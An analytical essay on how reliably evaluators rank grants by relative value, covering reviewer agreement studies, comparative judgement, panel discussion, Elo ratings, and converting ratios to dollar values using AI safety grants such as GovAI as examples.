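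Niemerg also tried to simulate the ten most active jurors with a language model, and found the results lacklustre. The simulated jurors tended to choose the first option when the options were in alphabetical order, and they often gave round factors such as 5 regardless of what the underlying weights implied. Asking every question in both orders would reveal the bias toward the first option, and taking the geometric mean of the two answers would largely cancel it.

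He instead gave the model the answer implied by an existing set of weights and told it to disagree less than 10% of the time. This made the suggestions more consistent, but they were then mostly a restatement of those weights with reasons attached. Jurors who followed the suggestions would add little new information.

Language models have similar problems when they evaluate other things. *Who can we trust?* (2026) reports that when models compare pieces of generated text in pairs, their performance varies substantially between tasks and their judgments can be biased and inconsistent. Grants are harder to compare than pieces of text because most of what matters about a grant happens outside the application.

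A fair test would have models judge pairs that people have already judged without seeing any AI suggestion. On Deep Funding's core projects, one juror matched another 63% of the time, so a model that matched individual jurors at that rate would predict a juror's choice as well as another juror would. Because jurors disagree, even a model that always chose the majority's favourite would match them only about 76% of the time.

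## How reliable the rankings are

A ranking can be reliable in three senses. Repeatability means an evaluator gives the same answer twice, agreement means different evaluators give the same answer, and accuracy means the answer is true. Good results on one don't guarantee good results on the next.

Suppose grant A is worth twice as much as grant B. An evaluator who says "ten times" in both March and September gives perfectly repeatable estimates. If a colleague says "half" on both dates, the colleague's estimates are also repeatable, but the two evaluators disagree. If the colleague says "ten times" instead, they agree, but both are wrong by a factor of five. This could easily happen if both rely on the reputation of A's researchers.

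Consistency between chained and direct ratios doesn't guarantee accuracy either. An evaluator who calculates every answer from one spreadsheet will be perfectly consistent, whatever numbers the spreadsheet contains. But when answers conflict, at least one of them must be wrong. QURI's evaluators often contradicted themselves, even though consistency is much easier to achieve than accuracy.

### How much averaging helps

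Averaging several people's estimates cancels part of their errors, but only the part they don't share. Suppose each evaluator's estimate of a ratio has an error with a standard deviation of 0.5 on a log₁₀ scale, which is a factor of about 3. If the errors follow a bell curve, the chance that the average of n evaluators puts two grants in the right order is

P = Φ(log₁₀ R / s), where s = 0.5 × √((1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n).

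R is the true ratio, ρ is the correlation between any two evaluators' errors, and Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution below z standard deviations. For one evaluator and a true ratio of 2, this is Φ(0.30/0.5), or 73%.

| True ratio | One evaluator | Six, independent errors | Six, errors correlated at 0.5 | Unlimited number, errors correlated at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 58% | 68% | 60% | 61% |
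| 2 | 73% | 93% | 78% | 80% |
| 5 | 92% | over 99% | 97% | 98% |
| 10 | 98% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

If evaluators' errors have a correlation of 0.5, six evaluators are only as informative as 1.7 independent ones, and adding more evaluators can never raise that number above two. A funder would do better to find two people whose errors are unrelated than to add a seventh person from the same group.

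Evaluators from one community are likely to share errors because they have read the same essays and heard the same opinions about organisations. When they don't know what a grant achieved, they may fall back on those opinions. They may also share a view about what matters, so if the community overrates theory relative to policy work, its evaluators will all tend to overrate theory grants.

The six readers also share a single briefing. If it doesn't mention that a project had another funder, they may all give the grant too much credit. Nobody can detect this from the spread of their answers, because a shared error doesn't make them disagree.

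When two grants differ in value by 25%, even six independent evaluators rank them correctly only about two thirds of the time, so a funder shouldn't pay much attention to which one ranks higher.

### Agreement between grant reviewers

Research funders have studied agreement for decades, because they routinely ask several scientists to score the same application. The usual measure is inter-rater reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applications. If τ² is the variance of the applications' underlying quality and σ² is the variance of one reviewer's error, then

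reliability of an average of n reviewers = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n).

A reliability of 1 means that reviewers always agree, and 0 means that their scores have nothing in common.

One of the largest datasets comes from four Norwegian funders. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) analysed 89,284 of its approximately 135,000 reviews, covering 24,690 applications. *When zero may not be zero* (Erosheva, Martinková and Lee, 2021) used scores from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the American Institute of Biological Sciences (AIBS), which organises reviews for other funders. The most pessimistic result comes from *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018), in which 43 reviewers scored 25 applications in a replica of the NIH process.

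| Data | Applications | Reliability of one reviewer | Reliability of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian funders | 24,690 | 0.18 to 0.29 | 0.50 to 0.65, with 3.5 to 4.7 reviewers |
| NIH | 2,076 | 0.34 | 0.61, with three reviewers |
| AIBS | 72 | 0.37 | 0.64, with three reviewers |
| NIH replica | 25 | 0 | 0 |

A common threshold for good reliability is 0.75. The Norwegian funders would need 8 to 14 reviewers per application to reach it.

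If a funder accepts the top fifth of applications, and both quality and errors follow bell curves, then with a reliability of 0.61 about 63% of the accepted applications would belong in the top fifth. With one reviewer and a reliability of 0.34, about 49% would, compared with 20% if the funder picked at random. These figures are optimistic because they assume that reviewers share no errors. Inter-rater reliability counts any opinion that all the reviewers share as part of the application's quality.

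#### Why one study found no agreement

The result of zero is less surprising because all 25 applications in the replica were fairly good: each had won NIH funding, either at once or after a revision. Reliability falls when applications are closer in quality, even if reviewers are just as careful. For example, a single NIH reviewer has a reliability of 0.34 over the full range of applications. In a shortlist with a quarter of the variance in quality, that would fall to 0.11, and the reliability of three reviewers together would fall from 0.61 to 0.28.

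Erosheva and colleagues estimated reliability using only the best-scoring applications in their own data. When these made up less than about 70% of the total, the estimate was zero for both funders. They conclude that a zero from such a sample doesn't show that peer review is arbitrary. They add that the standard method can also return exactly zero by chance when each application has only two or three reviewers.

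This is a good defence of using peer review to screen out weak applications. It is less reassuring for a funder that has already done so and must choose among the strong ones, because that choice depends on how much reviewers agree about the shortlisted applications. The estimate of zero probably understates that agreement, because Erosheva and colleagues selected the best applications using the same scores they then tested, which makes the average scores look more alike than the applications really are.

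*The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* supports the same conclusion. Pairs of reviewers agreed on whether 81% to 82% of the poorer applications were good enough to fund, but on only 33% to 35% of the top-scoring ones. Pairs with more expertise agreed no more often.

The same effect can make relative values look more reliable than they are when the items differ as widely as QURI's 15 research documents did. If the standard deviation of such documents' values is a factor of 100 and the typical error is a factor of 10, the variances on a log10 scale are 4 and 1, so reliability is 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8. If the same evaluator makes errors of the same size on grants whose values have a standard deviation of a factor of 2, reliability drops to 0.08. A funder should measure reliability on the kinds of grants it has to choose between.

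Reviewers can also give similar scores without distinguishing between applications. The Norwegian foundation Dam had the least disagreement of the four funders, with scores differing from the application's mean by an average of 0.54 points on a seven-point scale. It also had the lowest reliability, 0.18, because its scores were bunched together. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports very high agreement in a European Union research programme and suggests that the high quality of the proposals may be part of the reason.

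#### What affects disagreement

Hesselberg and colleagues found about 15% more disagreement among specialists' scores than among other reviewers', the opposite of what they expected. Specialists may notice more of the issues on which informed people differ, or they may receive the hardest applications. More thorough reviews had about 6% less disagreement.

Correcting each reviewer's scores for habitual harshness or leniency would have reduced disagreement by only about 1.5%. Most of the disagreement came from how particular reviewers reacted to particular applications. Similar corrections may matter more for relative values. A seven-point scale limits how far two people's scoring habits can differ, whereas one of QURI's researchers used a range of relative values millions of times as wide as another's.

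Feedback hasn't had a clear effect either. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* describes a randomised trial in which reviewers received either personal or general feedback. Reviewers' scores differed by about as much in both groups, although the group with general feedback agreed more about which applications were eligible. Agreement on scores was very low in the first year and no better in the second.

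Some disagreement is useful because reviewers who know different things make different mistakes, which tend to cancel out when their rankings are averaged. A group that agrees almost perfectly may be too alike to catch one another's errors.

All this evidence concerns applications for future work, usually scored on a short scale. Evaluators of finished grants have more facts, which should help. But they also have to estimate how much better one grant was than another, and what would have happened without the money.

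### Comparative judgement of school essays

Exam researchers have tested pairwise comparison more directly through comparative judgement, in which an examiner reads two essays and says which is better. A model based on Thurstone's work uses many such choices to place the essays on a scale. A reliability statistic then estimates how much of the variation in the essays' positions reflects real differences between them rather than noise.

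Some studies report very high reliability. *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order* (Whitehouse and Pollitt, 2012) reported a reliability of 0.97 for 564 geography essays compared by 23 teachers and examiners. The adaptive software used earlier results to pair essays that seemed similar in quality. This should save work, because comparing an excellent essay with a terrible one adds little information.

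The adaptive method can also make unreliable rankings look reliable. *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment* (Bramley and Wheadon, 2015) showed by simulation that the reliability statistic can exceed 0.8 even when the judgments are random.

Suppose, for example, that examiners decide every comparison by tossing a coin. Some essays win their first few comparisons by luck, and the software then pairs them with other lucky winners. Half of them win again, and the model gives them extra credit for beating highly rated opponents. The software rarely pairs them with the lowest-rated essays, so few results can show that the gap between top and bottom isn't real.

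In *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement*, Vitello and Bramley (2017) checked whether this happens with real examiners, using English essays from the GCSE, an exam that pupils in England take at about 16. According to *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking*, separate sets of examiners compared 150 essays of about 500 words each in adaptive and random pairs.

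| Choice of pairs | Reported reliability | Noise as a share of the scale's standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 0.97 | 17% |
| Every pair, for a subset of the essays | 0.82 | 42% |
| Non-adaptive | 0.70 | 55% |

The last column is the square root of 1 minus the reliability. By the reported figures, the adaptive scale was about three times as precise as the non-adaptive one. That extra precision was apparently not real, because the non-adaptive scale correlated slightly better with the principal examiner's marks, both for the same essays and for other essays by the same pupils.

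QURI's app is adaptive too, because merge sort chooses each pair based on the earlier answers. It asks for ratios, though, so the size of the inflation in reliability could be quite different. Still, an analyst shouldn't calculate reliability from how neatly one such set of answers fits a scale. It is safer to divide the evaluators into two groups at random, calculate a scale for each group, and see how well the two scales match. This takes more evaluators and can't reveal errors that both groups share.

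### Ratio questions in health research

Health researchers also need to compare things that share no common unit, such as blindness and chronic pain, so they have asked people for ratios. In a person trade-off, someone says how many people a programme would have to cure of one condition to do as much good as curing a given number of people of another.

The answers often fail the same multiplication test as QURI's. When researchers ask people to compare two conditions directly, the number people give tends not to match the product of the earlier answers that connect those conditions. So this kind of inconsistency isn't limited to AI safety grants or to the people QURI recruited.

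The Global Burden of Disease study, which estimates how much health the world loses to each illness and injury, originally relied on person trade-offs by small groups of health professionals. For the 2010 edition, the researchers surveyed tens of thousands of people and mainly asked the simpler question of which of two described people was healthier. They inferred the distances between conditions from how often respondents disagreed.

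Choices between pairs of conditions can show that one is much worse than the other, but not where either lies between full health and death. The researchers therefore also asked some respondents harder questions about how programmes that save lives compare with programmes that prevent illness, and used the answers to fix the ends of the scale.

A grantmaker could divide the work in the same way, using simple choices to order the grants and a few careful ratio questions to estimate how much they differ. The obstacle is having too few evaluators. If all six prefer the same grant, the grantmaker can't tell from their choices whether it is 5 or 500 times as good. Deep Funding has more than six jurors, but few of them judge the same pair.

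### Whether discussion improves judgments

Evaluators usually agree more after they talk. In QURI's grants experiment, the final estimates were closer together than the early ones, but the experiment had only one group, so nobody could tell whether the discussion had made the estimates more accurate.

*Your comments are meaner than your score* (Pier, Raclaw and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment in which four panels reviewed overlapping sets of applications, drawn from 25 in cancer research. The researchers recruited 42 scientists with NIH reviewing experience. In each panel, three reviewers scored each application before the meeting. The panel then discussed the better-scoring half of its applications for about 15 minutes each, and every member gave a final score.

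The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for what chance would produce and negative for anything worse.

| | Agreement within panels | Agreement between panels |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned reviewers, before discussion | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| Assigned reviewers, after discussion | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Whole panel, after discussion | 0.67 | −0.05 |

Reviewers on the same panel agreed much more after the discussion, but different panels agreed less with one another. If discussion had mainly helped reviewers recognise good applications, agreement between panels should have increased too.

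Panels that start with the same average score can reach different final scores after discussion. In two panels that reviewed the same application, the reviewers' scores before the meeting averaged 3, on a scale from 1 (best) to 9 (worst). In the first panel, all three reviewers had moved to 4 by the end of the discussion. The chair then remarked that the panel had raised serious concerns and that 4 was still a very good score, and all three changed to 5. The second panel stayed at 3. On the final scale, which runs from 10 to 90, the application got 50 from the first panel and 30 from the second.

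The study is small, with only 12 applications discussed in more than one panel, and the growth in the gap between panels just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051). All the applications were also good enough to win funding eventually, which lowers agreement for the reasons above. Some of the agreement within panels comes from NIH rules, because other members are expected to stay within the range of the three assigned reviewers' scores or announce that they are going outside it.

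But an experiment at the Academy of Finland, which Pier and colleagues cite, gives the result some support. Thirty reviewers, randomly split into two panels, scored the same 65 applications, and discussion didn't make their scores more reliable either.

Panels may have diverged partly because they were working out what the scores meant. The researchers counted 71 exchanges, lasting about 31 minutes in total, in which reviewers justified a score or challenged someone else's. Each panel could settle on its own idea of what deserves a 4. Relative values should reduce this problem, because "five times as valuable as the reference grant" means the same thing to all panels that share a definition of value.

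#### Sharing facts without sharing errors

Discussion can correct errors that averaging can't. Suppose five of six evaluators believe that a fellow could not have studied without a grant, and the sixth knows that the university had already offered to pay. Averaging gives this fact one sixth of the weight. If the sixth evaluator mentions it, the other five can correct their estimates.

But discussion can also turn independent errors into shared ones. In the earlier example, the average of six independent evaluators puts the better grant first 93% of the time. If they all adopt the view of the most confident person, who is no more accurate than the others, they will agree completely but put the better grant first only 73% of the time.

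Structured elicitation is meant to keep the benefit without this drawback. In the Delphi method, which Sempere suggested as a model for later experiments, people make private estimates, see the group's anonymous answers and sometimes its reasons, and then revise their estimates privately. In a 1999 review, Gene Rowe and George Wright found that Delphi groups were more accurate than simple averages in 12 studies, less accurate in two and about equal in two. Delphi groups also did better than ordinary discussion groups in five of eight studies. Most of these studies used questions with known answers, so the results may not apply to grants, where no estimate can be shown to be right.

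Sharing scores can still cause problems when they are anonymous. Jacqueline Lane and colleagues ran two field experiments in which evaluators of research proposals saw other people's scores and could revise their own. Evaluators lowered their scores more after seeing lower ones than they raised them after seeing higher ones. A commenter drew on this research to warn Sempere that sharing information can make funding more conservative.

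That bias would be harmful if most of the value comes from one or two grants out of nine, because the best grant may be one that only a few people appreciate at first. A sensible procedure is to have evaluators exchange facts and reasons before they see any numbers, and to keep the original estimates. The funder can then ask which new fact explains any large drop in a grant's estimated value in the second round.

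### Testing accuracy when nobody knows the true value

Rankings of grants can't be checked against a known true value. Erosheva and colleagues point out that even ordinary peer review has no accepted gold standard. Researchers have used publications and citations instead, and *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* reports only a weak relationship between those measures and reviewers' scores. This is weak evidence against the reviewers. Critics object that publications and citations don't capture novelty or rigour, and studies of grant productivity can only include funded applications, which again leaves out most of the range of scores.

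Researchers can also create proposals whose correct order they know. *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* compared scores for a strong simulated proposal and three riskier versions of it. On the NIH scale, where lower is better, the strong version averaged 1.95, the version with a risky approach averaged 3.49, the version with a risky investigator averaged 2.78, and the version with both averaged 4.03.

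Reviewers clearly noticed the weaknesses on average, but individual scores varied a lot. If the scores roughly follow bell curves, a random reviewer of the strong version would give a better score than a random reviewer of the risky-approach version about 83% of the time, and than a random reviewer of the risky-investigator version about 73% of the time. A grantmaker could test evaluators similarly with invented grant reports, but noticing a planted flaw is easier than judging how much a real theory project mattered.

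#### A repeat session

The simplest test is to ask the same people about the same grants again some months later. Sempere listed this as a possible improvement to his app, with the old and new comparisons shown side by side. For a fair test, evaluators should see their old answers only after giving the new ones. Reversing some of the pairs would also help, so that people can't just repeat a remembered number.

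Suppose an evaluator's answers in two sessions typically differ by a factor of 3.2, or 0.5 on a log₁₀ scale. Each answer then contains momentary noise with a standard deviation of 0.35, which accounts for half of the error variance in the earlier example. Averaging the two sessions would raise the evaluator's chance of ordering A and B correctly from 73% to 76%. Averaging one session each from two people with independent errors would raise it to 80% instead. A reader of Sempere's survey suggested asking people about each pair several times. This would help a little, but adding another evaluator is usually a better use of the time.

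#### A second panel

Hesselberg and colleagues say that the most direct way to measure the reliability of panel decisions is to have independent panels judge the same applications, but that this is usually too expensive. Repeating the evaluation of nine grants would take evaluators another 10 to 30 hours at the rate of QURI's experiment.

The test reveals different things depending on who joins the second panel. In the next table, each panel has six evaluators with the same typical error as before, and A is worth twice as much as B.

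| Source of the evaluators' errors | Each panel is right | The two panels agree |
|---|---|---|
| All errors independent | 93% | 87% |
| Half of the error variance shared by everyone in both panels | 78% | 87% |
| Half of the error variance shared within each panel, but not between them | 78% | 66% |

The two panels in the first row agree as often as those in the second, even though they are right much more often. A funder that sees 87% agreement therefore can't tell which row describes its own panels. It should recruit the second panel from outside the first panel's community and give it a separately written briefing. The panels will probably agree less often, but their agreement will be better evidence that they are right. The average of two such panels would be right 87% of the time, compared with 79% for a single panel of twelve people who all share half of their error variance.

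The outsiders have to know enough to judge the grants. For AI safety, the second panel might include machine learning researchers and former civil servants who have no ties to the funder. If they value a policy seminar much more highly than the first panel did, the funder won't know which panel is right, but it can look for more evidence about the seminar.

#### Forecasts of a later verdict

A third test builds on Gooen's suggestion that evaluators predict a council's verdict. The council should meet later, with more time and evidence than the evaluators had, such as interviews with grantees and several more years of results. It doesn't need to examine every grant. If the funder picks a tenth of them at random after the predictions are in, evaluators have a reason to take care over all of them.

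Comparing evaluators' forecasts with the panel's values gives each evaluator a track record. If someone gives 90% intervals for 20 grants, about 18 of the panel's values should fall inside them. If only 10 do, the intervals are too narrow, and the funder can widen that person's future intervals. The funder can also give more weight to people whose forecasts are consistently close.

Forecasts of the panel's judgments show whether a quick judgment can replace a slow one. If it can, forecasting would be useful to a funder with hundreds of grants, though accurate forecasts would repeat any mistakes the panel makes.

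Some of the facts behind a value can be checked without a panel. A funder can find out how many people on MIRI stipends were still working on AI safety five years later, or whether unsuccessful fellowship applicants found other money for the same research. Evaluators could forecast these facts when they assign values. An evaluator whose forecasts are badly wrong has probably misjudged the grant too, though accurate forecasts don't guarantee that the evaluator is right about how much the facts matter.

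## Relative values compared with estimates in an absolute unit

Instead of using ratios, a funder can estimate each grant's value directly, for example in percentage points of existential risk removed. Direct estimates contain more information, because a funder can calculate the ratios from them but can't recover the values from the ratios alone. The main argument for ratios is that evaluators may know them much more precisely than the absolute values.

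### Uncertainty that two grants share

Suppose two policy grants matter only if governments end up controlling how companies develop AI, and an evaluator puts the probability of that at 0.1% to 10%. If it happens, grant A is worth 2 to 8 units and grant B 1 to 4. The 90% interval for each grant's absolute value then spans a factor of about 120. The probability is the same for both grants, so it cancels when A's value is divided by B's. The 90% interval for that ratio is 0.75 to 5.3, a factor of about 7, and the evaluator can be 88% confident that A is better. Someone who saw only the two absolute ranges and treated them as independent would calculate 63%.

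How much cancels depends on the correlation ρ between the logarithms of the two values. If both have the same standard deviation σ, then

standard deviation of the ratio's logarithm = σ × √(2(1 − ρ)).

The ratio is more certain than the values only if ρ is above 0.5. In the example, ρ is about 0.92. If the values of a policy seminar and a theory project depended on entirely unrelated things, ρ would be 0, and if each value spanned a factor of 100, their ratio would span a factor of about 670. Ratios therefore help least with unlike grants, which most need a common scale. Even unlike grants share some uncertainty, though, such as how likely an AI catastrophe is.

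Ackva, Phelan and colleagues (2023) apply this reasoning to climate grants at Founders Pledge, which advises its members on where to donate. They list four uncertainties about a typical advocacy grant: whether someone else would have funded it (a factor of 3), whether the advocacy changes policy (10), whether the policy works at home (10) and whether its effects spread abroad (10). They multiply these to get 3,000, and say that such uncertainty makes it seem impossible to tell whether a grant meets a fixed bar. The factor of 3,000 is the ratio between the best case on all four and the worst case on all four. If the four ranges are independent 90% intervals, the combined 90% interval is narrower but still spans a factor of about 63.

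They then compare two invented organisations, a European advocate of removing carbon dioxide from the air and an American supporter of advanced geothermal energy. They assume that advocacy multiplies the effect of a donation by 5 to 20, and they apply the same multiplier to both organisations, so it hardly affects which comes out ahead. The geothermal group comes out ahead in 91% of the simulations. Its average value is 123, about 33 times the carbon removal group's 3.7 (the figure in the text is 40).

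The 91% depends on the assumption that the uncertainty is shared. If advocacy multiplies a donation by 20 in Europe and by 5 in the United States, the two factors don't cancel, and the model overstates the geothermal group's lead fourfold.

In May 2023, Founders Pledge gave another reason for comparing climate grants with each other. A direct estimate requires so many uncertain assumptions that an analyst has a lot of freedom to reach a high figure. Applying the same assumptions to every grant limits that freedom.

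#### A funder that gave up its absolute unit

Founders Pledge used to estimate "Petrov points" for grants meant to benefit the distant future. One point meant that a million dollars improved the value of the whole future by a hundred-millionth of a percent. According to its *How we use Elo ratings to evaluate long-term funding opportunities*, the estimates took many staff a long time, had little evidence behind them, were hard to explain to outsiders, and required another meeting for every update.

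Founders Pledge replaced the points with a version of the Elo ratings used in chess. Researchers compare two charities, record a win, a loss or a tie, and give their reasons. The winner takes rating points from the loser, and more if the win was unexpected. A lead of 200 points represents a tenfold difference in value.

Rating charities by Elo is quicker, but the researchers never estimate how much better one charity is than another. Under the standard Elo formula, a charity with a 200-point lead wins about 76% of comparisons, and Founders Pledge chose to treat that lead as meaning ten times the value. A charity that is reliably 10% better than another could end up with a rating many times as high. A single comparison also gives little information. In one of Founders Pledge's invented examples, a newly added charity rated 100 beats one rated 603. Their ratings become 130 and 462, so the winner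 still appears less than a third as valuable as the loser.

### Changes of unit and beliefs about the future

Another possible advantage, which Sempere credits to Gooen, is that ratios may stay the same when a funder changes its unit or its view of the future. Suppose two grants reduce existential risk by 0.02 and 0.01 percentage points. If the funder decides the future will contain ten times as many people as it had thought, both grants become ten times as valuable, but the ratio of their values is still 2.

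However, the value of either grant relative to a malaria charity rises roughly tenfold, because most of the charity's benefits go to people alive today. A new unit can also change ratios within one field. Saving 100 children is worth the same as saving 100 elderly people when measured in lives, but four times as much when measured in years of life, if the children each have 60 years left and the elderly people each have 15.

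For the nine AI grants, a change in when someone expects advanced AI would matter more. If they come to believe it will arrive within three years, a five-year PhD fellowship loses value compared with policy seminars that start immediately.

### A direct estimate for the Oxford grant

Sempere's main alternative to ratios is to break a grant's effect into steps and estimate each one. His example is GovAI, the Oxford group led by Allan Dafoe. He considers one path, in which Google DeepMind builds artificial general intelligence (AGI) in Britain before 2030. AGI is roughly AI that can do most things people can. He first gave single figures and then ranges. The last column gives the mean of each range, with anything above 100% cut off, as in his code.

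| Step | Single figure | Range | Mean of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives before 2030 | 12% | 1% to 30% | 9% |
| If so, someone builds it in Britain | 30% | 10% to 50% | 25% |
| If so, the builder is DeepMind | 90% | 80% to 100% | 89% |
| GovAI's improvement in the chance that it goes well | 5 points | 0.1 to 10 points | 2.6 points |
| Reduction in existential risk | 0.162 points | | 0.052 points |

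The single figures multiply to 0.12 × 0.30 × 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.00162, or 0.162 percentage points. Sempere reports 0.081, exactly half. He assumed GovAI would raise the chance of things going well from 50% to 55%, and he seems to have multiplied by the 50% as well. That would be correct for a relative improvement of 5%, from 50% to 52.5%, but he describes a rise of 5 percentage points.

He reports 0.52 for the ranges, ten times the recomputed mean of 0.052. The digits match, so a misplaced decimal point is a likely explanation. He says his second estimate is about six times as high as his first. With the arithmetic corrected, it is about a third as high, mainly because he became less optimistic about the last step. He later refers to an estimate of 0.72 without explaining its source.

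He then uses Linch Zhang's estimate that funders should be willing to pay $100 million to $1 billion to reduce existential risk by 0.01 points. GovAI's work would be worth $7.2 billion to $72 billion if it reduced the risk by 0.72 points, and $520 million to $5.2 billion if it reduced it by 0.052 points.

Even the lowest of these figures, $520 million, is about 1,200 times the grant of $429,770, so Sempere's conclusion that GovAI was an outstanding opportunity still holds despite the errors. But his chain covers all of GovAI's work, and the grant paid for only part of it. If that work is worth $520 million, the grant would break even if it were responsible for 0.08% of the effect.

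The result is also very uncertain. Sempere's ranges imply a 90% interval of roughly 0.0006 to 0.2 points, a factor of almost 400, and most of that uncertainty comes from the last step. He based his original 5 points mostly on Dafoe's later job as DeepMind's head of long-term strategy and governance, which he took as a sign that GovAI was getting people into positions where they could influence safety. He calls this method very crude.

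#### Lifland's objection

Lifland thought the estimate was too optimistic, and he trusted it even less than most quick calculations. He believed GovAI would have most of its impact through field-building (bringing people into AI governance and developing their skills), which the chain leaves out. In reply, Sempere repeated his point about Dafoe's job and said the rough estimate was still meaningful.

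The reply defends one number in the chain but doesn't address the omission. But leaving out a benefit makes an estimate too low, so omitting field-building can't be why the figure is too high. Lifland could be right on both points if the chain overstates GovAI's influence at DeepMind and also omits GovAI's more important work. The chain also leaves out every future in which AGI arrives after 2030 or another company builds it.

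Lifland could name the missing channel because Sempere had written down the steps. Readers can also use the published inputs to find the arithmetic errors. If an evaluator says only that the Oxford grant is worth 3.3 times as much as the scholarships, a critic can disagree but can't tell whether the evaluator forgot field-building or multiplied incorrectly.

The benefit here comes from listing the steps, which evaluators can also do for ratios. For two grants that have their effects through DeepMind, an evaluator could compare how many staff each grant influenced and how senior they were, without estimating when AGI will arrive. A critic could then challenge each part of the comparison.

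Sempere acknowledges that GovAI had an unusually clear written account of how its work could help. Writing one for every small grant might take too long, though he hopes evaluators could reuse templates. By the end of the experiment, he was more convinced that direct estimates of risk reduction are feasible, though they take some effort.

### Ratios as a way of storing estimates

Asking people for ratios is different from recording the results as ratios. An analyst could build a causal model for each grant and publish only the ratios between the grants' values, or ask evaluators for ratios and convert the answers into percentage points of risk. Sempere thinks ratios may remain a promising format even if asking people for quick estimates of them turns out to work poorly.

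In 2023, Gooen proposed such a format, called a relative value function. It is a program that takes the names of any two items and returns a probability distribution for the ratio of their values.

One example concerns an organisation that runs conferences and an online forum. It can compare two conferences fairly precisely, perhaps by the number of useful connections people made, and two forum posts by how much people read and discussed them. Comparing a conference with a post is much harder. Suppose the staff make these three estimates:

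- The Berlin conference is worth 1 to 2 times as much as the Prague one.
- Post B is worth 1 to 2 times as much as post A.
- The Prague conference is worth 10 to 1,000 times as much as post A.

The four items form six pairs, and the program works out the other three. For example, it compares Berlin with post A by multiplying the first estimate by the third.

Suppose the staff instead record every item separately in units of post A. Prague is worth 10 to 1,000, and Berlin about 14 to 1,450. Someone who divides these ranges as if they were unrelated will conclude that Berlin is worth 0.05 to 37 times as much as Prague and has a 57% chance of being better, compared with 95% in the original estimate.

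The program avoids this by using the same random draw of the uncertain exchange rate for both conferences. In one draw, Prague might be worth 300 posts and Berlin 390. In another, they might be worth 20 and 32. The program divides Berlin's value by Prague's within each draw, which cancels the exchange rate and gives ratios of 1.3 and 1.6.

#### Whether the table adds any information

One reader objected that a consistent table of ratios contains no more information than one of its columns. If the column gives every item's value relative to post A, dividing two entries gives any other ratio. Gooen replied that this works for distributions only if the column also records their joint distribution, which includes how they are correlated. People who list values in a single unit almost never record this.

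Both of them are right. A list of absolute values that kept the same random draws would also contain all the ratios, so the advantage comes from the correlations rather than from having no unit. Gooen described the table as a way of presenting one underlying set of values. He preferred ratios because people find them easier to think about than joint distributions on an arbitrary scale, and because several teams can join their tables if the tables share at least one item.

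The format also has drawbacks. Somebody has to write and maintain the code. A single distribution for a ratio works badly when either item might have zero or negative value, so Gooen suggested that a function could return the two items' values together instead.

Like Sempere's tree, the program derives every ratio from a few inputs, so its consistency is no evidence that those inputs are right.

### Whether the best grant was worth its cost

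Multiplying every grant's value by the same number leaves the ranking and the ratios unchanged. Suppose three grants cost $100,000 each and have relative values of 1, 2 and 10. If one unit is worth $1 million to the funder, all three were good investments. If it is worth $1,000, even the best one returned only a tenth of its cost. Dividing 100 points among the grants doesn't show which case applies, because the shares add up to 100 even when every grant was worth less than it cost.

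Ackva and colleagues argue that relative impact is what ultimately matters, since funders choose between options. That is true for a funder that must spend a fixed budget on the grants it is considering. A funder that could save the money or give it to another cause has to know how the grants compare with those alternatives. It could add an alternative to the list, such as the weakest grant it would normally make, but comparing an AI grant with a malaria charity this way may be as hard as making a direct estimate.

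#### Converting the scale with one anchor

A funder that has a scale of relative values needs a direct estimate for only one item, the anchor. If v_i is the relative value of grant i and the anchor has relative value v_a and absolute value V_a, then

absolute value of grant i = V_a × v_i / v_a.

The table applies this to one evaluator's least squares scale, on which the Oxford grant is worth 8,165 times as much as the Stanford grant. The Oxford grant is the anchor, with three of the risk reductions discussed above. Each reduction of 0.01 points is worth $100 million, the low end of Zhang's range. For simplicity, the table attributes everything GovAI did to the grant.

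| Grant | Cost | Value if Oxford = 0.052 points | Value if Oxford = 0.162 points | Value if Oxford = 0.52 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | $0.43 million | $520 million | $1,620 million | $5,200 million |
| MIRI | $0.15 million | $1.7 million | $5.2 million | $17 million |
| Ought | $0.53 million | $0.48 million | $1.5 million | $4.8 million |
| Wilson Center | $0.40 million | $0.25 million | $0.79 million | $2.5 million |
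| Berkeley | $1.15 million | $0.18 million | $0.58 million | $1.8 million |
| Stanford | $0.10 million | $0.06 million | $0.20 million | $0.64 million |

The other three grants are worth far more than they cost in every column. With the recomputed mean of 0.052, Ought, the Wilson Center, Berkeley and Stanford are all worth less than they cost. With Sempere's reported 0.52, all nine grants are worth at least what they cost. An apparent error of one decimal place in the anchor therefore changes whether four grants are worth their cost, but doesn't change their ranking.

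The anchor's relative value can also be wrong. If the evaluator overrated Oxford tenfold compared with everything else, the other eight absolute values will be a tenth of what they should be, even if the direct estimate for Oxford is correct.

A second anchor can expose both errors. If a year of Paul Christiano's work reduces existential risk by 0.03 points, as one participant in Sempere's experiment guessed, and GovAI's work reduces it by 0.162 points, then GovAI's work is worth 5.4 years of Christiano's. Evaluators can compare that with their own ratio. If they would have said half a year, at least one of the two direct estimates or their ratio is badly wrong.

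#### GiveWell's anchor

The safest anchor is an item that researchers have studied thoroughly, but even then its estimated value can change a lot. GiveWell measures charities in multiples of cash transfers by GiveDirectly, a charity that gives about $1,000 to poor households in Africa. In *Re-evaluating the Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers* (2024), GiveWell used new evidence to raise its estimate of the value of cash to 2.6 times the old figure in Kenya and 3.8 times in Malawi. The biggest change was to count benefits to neighbours who receive no cash but gain from the extra spending.

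GiveWell estimates each programme's benefits separately, so the revision didn't change its estimates of other charities' value, only how many times better than cash they were. A programme rated at 10 times cash would drop to about 3 times if cash became 3.3 times as valuable. A funder that had calculated its grants' values from ratios to cash would instead have had to multiply all those values by 3.3.

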